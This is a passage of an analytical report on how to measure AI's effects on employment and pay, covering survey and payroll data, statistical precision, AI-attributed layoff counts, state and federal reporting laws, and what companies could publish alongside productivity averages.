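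The geometric mean is zero if even one person earns nothing, so it works better for household income, including benefits, than for pay. It also isn't much better than the ordinary mean at revealing losses in a very small group. If 99 workers gain 1% and one loses 30%, it still rises by 0.63%, compared with 0.69% for the ordinary mean. It falls once three workers in a hundred lose 30%, while the ordinary mean falls once four do.

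### What the available data can show

The Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate, covers people in and out of work and records their age, education and occupation. Interviewers ask about pay in only roughly a quarter of the households each month. They return to the same addresses a year later, so researchers can often compare one person's pay at two dates. But the survey doesn't follow people who move, and people who have lost a job may be more likely to move.

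The official wage survey of employers covers far more workers, and the government publishes pay percentiles from it for hundreds of occupations. But each year's figures combine three years of responses, so a sudden fall in pay would at first look smaller than it was. The survey also doesn't record workers' ages or follow them from one job to the next.

The Census Bureau's survey of businesses is quicker and asks about AI directly. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25.0% of American workplaces now use AI. This is a share of workplaces, not of workers. In an economy with 90 firms of 5 employees each and 10 firms of 500 each, if 18 of the small firms and 6 of the large ones use AI, then 24% of firms use it, but those firms employ 57% of the workers. SIEPR notes that surveys of AI adoption differ much less from one another when researchers weight each one by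 employment.

Business surveys can hide job losses in the same way. According to SIEPR, only 5% of firms in the Census data report any effect of AI on employment, and as many report gains as losses. But if the firms that added staff were small and those that cut staff were large, far more people lost a job than gained one. Trends are also hard to read because in November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI to produce goods and services and began asking about any business function, so results from before and after the change aren't comparable.

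Payroll records are detailed and available quickly. A paper published in August used ADP records through June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that official surveys either don't collect the information they need on young workers in AI-exposed jobs or are too imprecise. But when someone leaves a firm in the payroll sample, the researchers usually can't tell whether she found a better job or is out of work.

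The payroll study's headline figures also use different measures in different versions. The 2025 versions led with a relative decline of 13% in data up to July 2025, adjusted for problems at particular firms. The current version leads with the unadjusted gap, which is 19%. The unadjusted gap grew by 4 points in less than a year, from 15% to 19%, rather than the 6 points that comparing the headlines would suggest.

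Linked official records like Denmark's come closest to covering all five indicators, because they track each worker's earnings and occupation even after she changes jobs. But they are slow to become available, and the records in the latest Danish study end in December 2024.

The United States has some of the same data. The studies of layoffs in Pennsylvania and of Social Security records followed people's earnings for years, but such records rarely include occupation. American employers already report each worker's earnings to their state every quarter, and adding an occupation code to those reports would probably reveal more than any new survey. Researchers could then see what happened to the earnings of, say, every medical secretary who left a job.

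Until something like that exists, gaps in the data will influence what researchers find. Brookings warns of "streetlamp bias", meaning that research concentrates on questions with good data and may reach different conclusions than it would elsewhere. For example, the ADP sample mostly excludes freelancers and people at very small firms, so a large loss among self-employed translators could easily go unnoticed.

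### How small a change a survey can detect

Brookings notes that the household survey is too small to reveal much about narrow age groups at different levels of AI exposure. Suppose a survey finds 400 young workers in exposed occupations. The standard error of that count, the typical size of the error due to chance, is √400 = 20 workers, or 5%. Comparing that count with others increases the error, because each count adds its own.

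| What the researcher estimates, with 400 workers in each count | Standard error |
|---|---|
| The number of workers in one group | 5% |
| The change in that number between two dates | 7% |
| That change compared with the change in another group | 10% |

Researchers usually treat an estimate as more than chance only if it is at least about twice its standard error. A fall of 2% is too small to detect in any of the three rows. A gap of 19% would be detectable in the first row, where it is almost four times the standard error, and in the second, where it is 2.7 times. It is borderline in the third, at 1.9 times.

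Real surveys are usually somewhat less precise than this because they interview people in the same household or neighbourhood, who tend to resemble one another, and give some answers more weight than others to match the population. Pooling several months of interviews improves precision but delays the result. Each count would need to include about 20,000 workers for a 2% fall between two dates to be twice its standard error.

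Rare, large losses are difficult to detect in small samples. Suppose 4% of workers normally take a pay cut of more than 20%, and AI raises that share to 5%. A sample of 400 workers can't detect the increase, because the standard error of the share is about one percentage point. With 10,000 workers, the standard error is 0.2 points, and the increase would be clear.

The ADP sample has up to about 200,000 young workers in exposed occupations, so chance errors in its counts are tiny. But sample size doesn't correct for bias if the firms are unusual. Adding more ADP clients of the same kind wouldn't have brought the ADP figures closer to those of the American Community Survey, which showed a much smaller gap for young workers.

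### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

News reports tend to use a simpler indicator, the number of layoffs that employers attribute to AI. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 of these from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. As Lichtenberg explains, this includes only layoffs that a company announced and attributed to AI. It leaves out jobs that companies decide not to advertise and teams that shrink as people leave, which seem to account for most of the losses among young workers. Goldman's model put the net loss from AI at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June, roughly twice the monthly count of announced layoffs.

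Monthly counts of the job cuts that employers announce vary too much to measure AI's effects. The counts come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, and the totals are in Blumenfeld (2026), *Challenger Report*.

| Month in 2026 | Announced job cuts | Attributed to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
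| November | 75,321 | About 21,000 | 28% |

A few large companies can move the monthly total of job cuts attributed to AI by announcing plans, some of which will take years to carry out. Procter & Gamble, for instance, said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The total fell 97% between May and October and then rose 16-fold in November, but the harm from AI can't have changed that much.

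Annual totals are steadier, but AI's share of them can still mislead. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. AI's share of all announced cuts rose from about 5% to 21%. Part of that rise came from the 2.6-fold increase in cuts attributed to AI, and the rest came from a 41% drop in total cuts, partly because the government announced far fewer.

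The 142,393 cuts amount to about one American worker in a thousand. Layoffs in general are also low. Horsley and Martin (2026), in *U.S. employers cut more jobs in November than they added*, report that new applications for unemployment benefits have fallen to their lowest level in decades. That is reassuring about people who have jobs, but the figure mostly leaves out graduates looking for their first one, who normally can't claim these benefits.

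#### Why employers over-report and under-report

Companies have reasons to blame AI for layoffs that it didn't cause. Brookings notes that investors and others keep asking executives how they are using AI to save money. SIEPR adds that some layoffs seem to have been a way to free up cash to invest in AI. Andy Challenger, of the firm that counts the layoffs, said in April that the money for these jobs is going to AI whether or not AI is doing the work. The reason makes little difference to the person who loses the job. But if a company dismisses 100 people to pay for a data centre, there is no productivity gain yet to set against the loss.

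Companies have reasons not to tell the government that AI contributed to layoffs. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers who file a notice of mass layoffs whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. The National Law Review reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year, and none said yes. Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) recounts that Sarah Rodehorst, who runs a company that makes software for handling layoffs, told Bloomberg there is "real reputational risk" in attributing a layoff to AI. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that the checkbox will be of little use without clear guidance on what counts.

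Many layoffs don't require a notice. According to SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, a New York employer with at least 50 full-time staff must file one if it lays off 25 or more who make up at least a third of the staff at one location, or 250 in total. A company with 600 people in one office could therefore dismiss 199 of them without filing.

Neither 208,000 nor zero is a good estimate of how many people have lost their jobs to AI. The 208,000 figure includes layoffs that would have happened anyway and omits layoffs that AI caused but companies didn't attribute to it, and nobody knows which error is bigger.

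### Reporting laws and public trackers

Lawmakers have nevertheless built most of their proposals around asking employers.

| Measure | What employers must report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (federal) | Layoffs, unfilled jobs, hiring and retraining due to AI, every quarter | Before Congress |
| New York layoff notices | Whether technology contributed | In force since March 2025 |
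| New York AI Labor Information Act | AI's effects on hiring and business practices, every year | Passed by the legislature in June 2026; still unsigned in late August |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Whether a mass layoff is connected to AI or other technology | In force since October 2026 |
| California SB 951 | Whether AI caused a mass layoff, relocation or closure | Signed in September 2026; takes effect in July 2027 |

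Democratic Senator Mark Warner and Republican Senator Josh Hawley announced the federal bill in November 2025. Rep. Steven Horsford announced a House version in June, according to his office's *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026). The bill would apply to major companies and federal agencies. MeriTalk notes that it covers positions left unfilled because of AI as well as layoffs, which makes it better suited to the evidence than New York's checkbox. The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) reports that New York's newer bill would apply to businesses with more than 50 employees. Its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it at the end of August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

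California's law requires the state's employment department to publish a quarterly summary of displaced workers. It doesn't change which layoffs require notice or the penalties for failing to give it, according to *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, an analysis by Littler, a law firm that represents employers. A version that went before the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee also covered employers that permanently stop hiring for an occupation because of AI. Such a rule would address losses that layoff notices miss, but it would be hard to enforce because a company can always say it may hire again next year.

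All of these measures depend on employers knowing why they cut a job. The committee's staff proposed covering layoffs that AI caused "in whole or in substantial part". If a company loses a big client, buys an AI tool and then lets go of 50 people, its managers may not know how many they would have kept without the tool. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, which reviews six federal bills, also questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI.

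Employers could report what happened more easily than what caused it. A company knows how many people it hired last quarter, at what ages and for which jobs. Researchers can compare these figures across companies and occupations to estimate AI's effect. Stanford's AI Economic Indicators already work this way. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors publish them so that anyone can follow the trends in their payroll study as new data arrive. The indicators can't prove that AI caused a trend, but they don't depend on what companies are willing to admit.

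Apart from the new wording in the business survey, the Census Bureau has also asked workers which tasks they use AI for and how much time it saves them. The most useful next step would be to ask the same people again a year later, along with questions about their pay and hours, so that each worker's time savings could be compared with any pay gains.

### Cost, privacy and false alarms

Cost seems the weakest objection to better statistics, at least for governments. California's employment department expected an earlier version of SB 951 to cost $1.8 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026). That yearly cost is about $3 for each of the 137,050 job cuts that employers announced in the state from January to November. Employers would also have costs, mostly from working out and defending a reason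 for each layoff. Reporting how many people they hired and dismissed would be cheaper, because payroll software already holds those numbers.

Privacy is a more serious problem, because the most revealing statistics are about small groups. If a county has three court reporters and one loses most of her income, anyone who knows her could recognise her in a table of local pay. Statistical offices usually withhold figures for such small groups, which also hides any harm concentrated in them. They can combine several counties or years, or let approved researchers work with the full records in a secure setting and publish only the results. Linking records of AI use to individuals' pay would need particular care, since an employer could use the results to decide whom to replace.

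Tracking more indicators also produces more false alarms, as testing more groups does in an experiment. A government could reduce them by choosing a few indicators in advance and waiting for a decline to last several months, but people who really had lost out would then wait longer for help. Even a real decline may not be due to AI, since young people's employment fell similarly in earlier recessions.

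GovAI says that overreacting could waste money that workers need elsewhere, while preparing too little could leave people without support. The amount of evidence needed before acting should depend on the response. Longer unemployment benefits go only to people who are out of work, who need the money whatever the cause, so extending them because of a false alarm does little damage. A large programme to retrain office clerks is harder to justify on three months of data, because it could steer people away from jobs that aren't disappearing.

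### What a company should publish beside its average

Companies have the best data on their own workers and could prevent much of the confusion by publishing a few more numbers. For example, a hypothetical company with 1,000 support agents normally loses 150 a year and hires 150. In the year after it buys an AI tool, 150 leave again but it hires only 50. It then announces that AI has raised productivity by 15%.

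| What the company could report | Result |
|---|---|
| Problems solved per hour, average of all agents | +15% |
| The same, only for the 850 agents who were there in both years | +9% |
| The same for similar agents who didn't get the tool | +3% |
| Agents who solved fewer problems per hour than the year before | 22% with the tool, 15% without |
| Real hourly pay of the 850 | +1% |
| Number of agents | 1,000 to 900 |
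| New recruits | 150 to 50 |
| Total problems solved per hour | +3.5% |

The 15% figure is correct, but much of the difference between 15% and 9% arises because the people who left had solved fewer problems than those who stayed, and the company replaced only a third of them. Agents would have gained about 3 of the 9 points without the tool, just by getting more experience. AI therefore raised an agent's productivity by about 6%, and pay rose by much less.

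Companies are least likely to publish the fourth row. Some agents get slower every year for reasons such as harder customers, so the share who slowed down with the tool has to be compared with the share who slowed down without it. If the two groups are otherwise alike, AI must have slowed down at least 7% of the agents, the difference between 22% with the tool and 15% without it.

A good study would also report a range for each estimate, along with how many people had access to the tool, how many used it and how many dropped out of the data. Results by workers' earlier performance and length of service are worth including if the company chose the groups before looking at the results, because otherwise it could pick the groups that make the tool look best. The study would also report the quality of the work, since an agent can close more cases by giving worse answers.

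Some of these statistics are commercially sensitive, and a company with only 30 agents can't publish results for small groups without exposing individuals. But percentage changes reveal little to a competitor, and employees usually know the staff numbers already. If a company will add only one figure to its average, the number of people it hired, split by seniority, is probably the best choice, because none of its other figures include the people it didn't hire.
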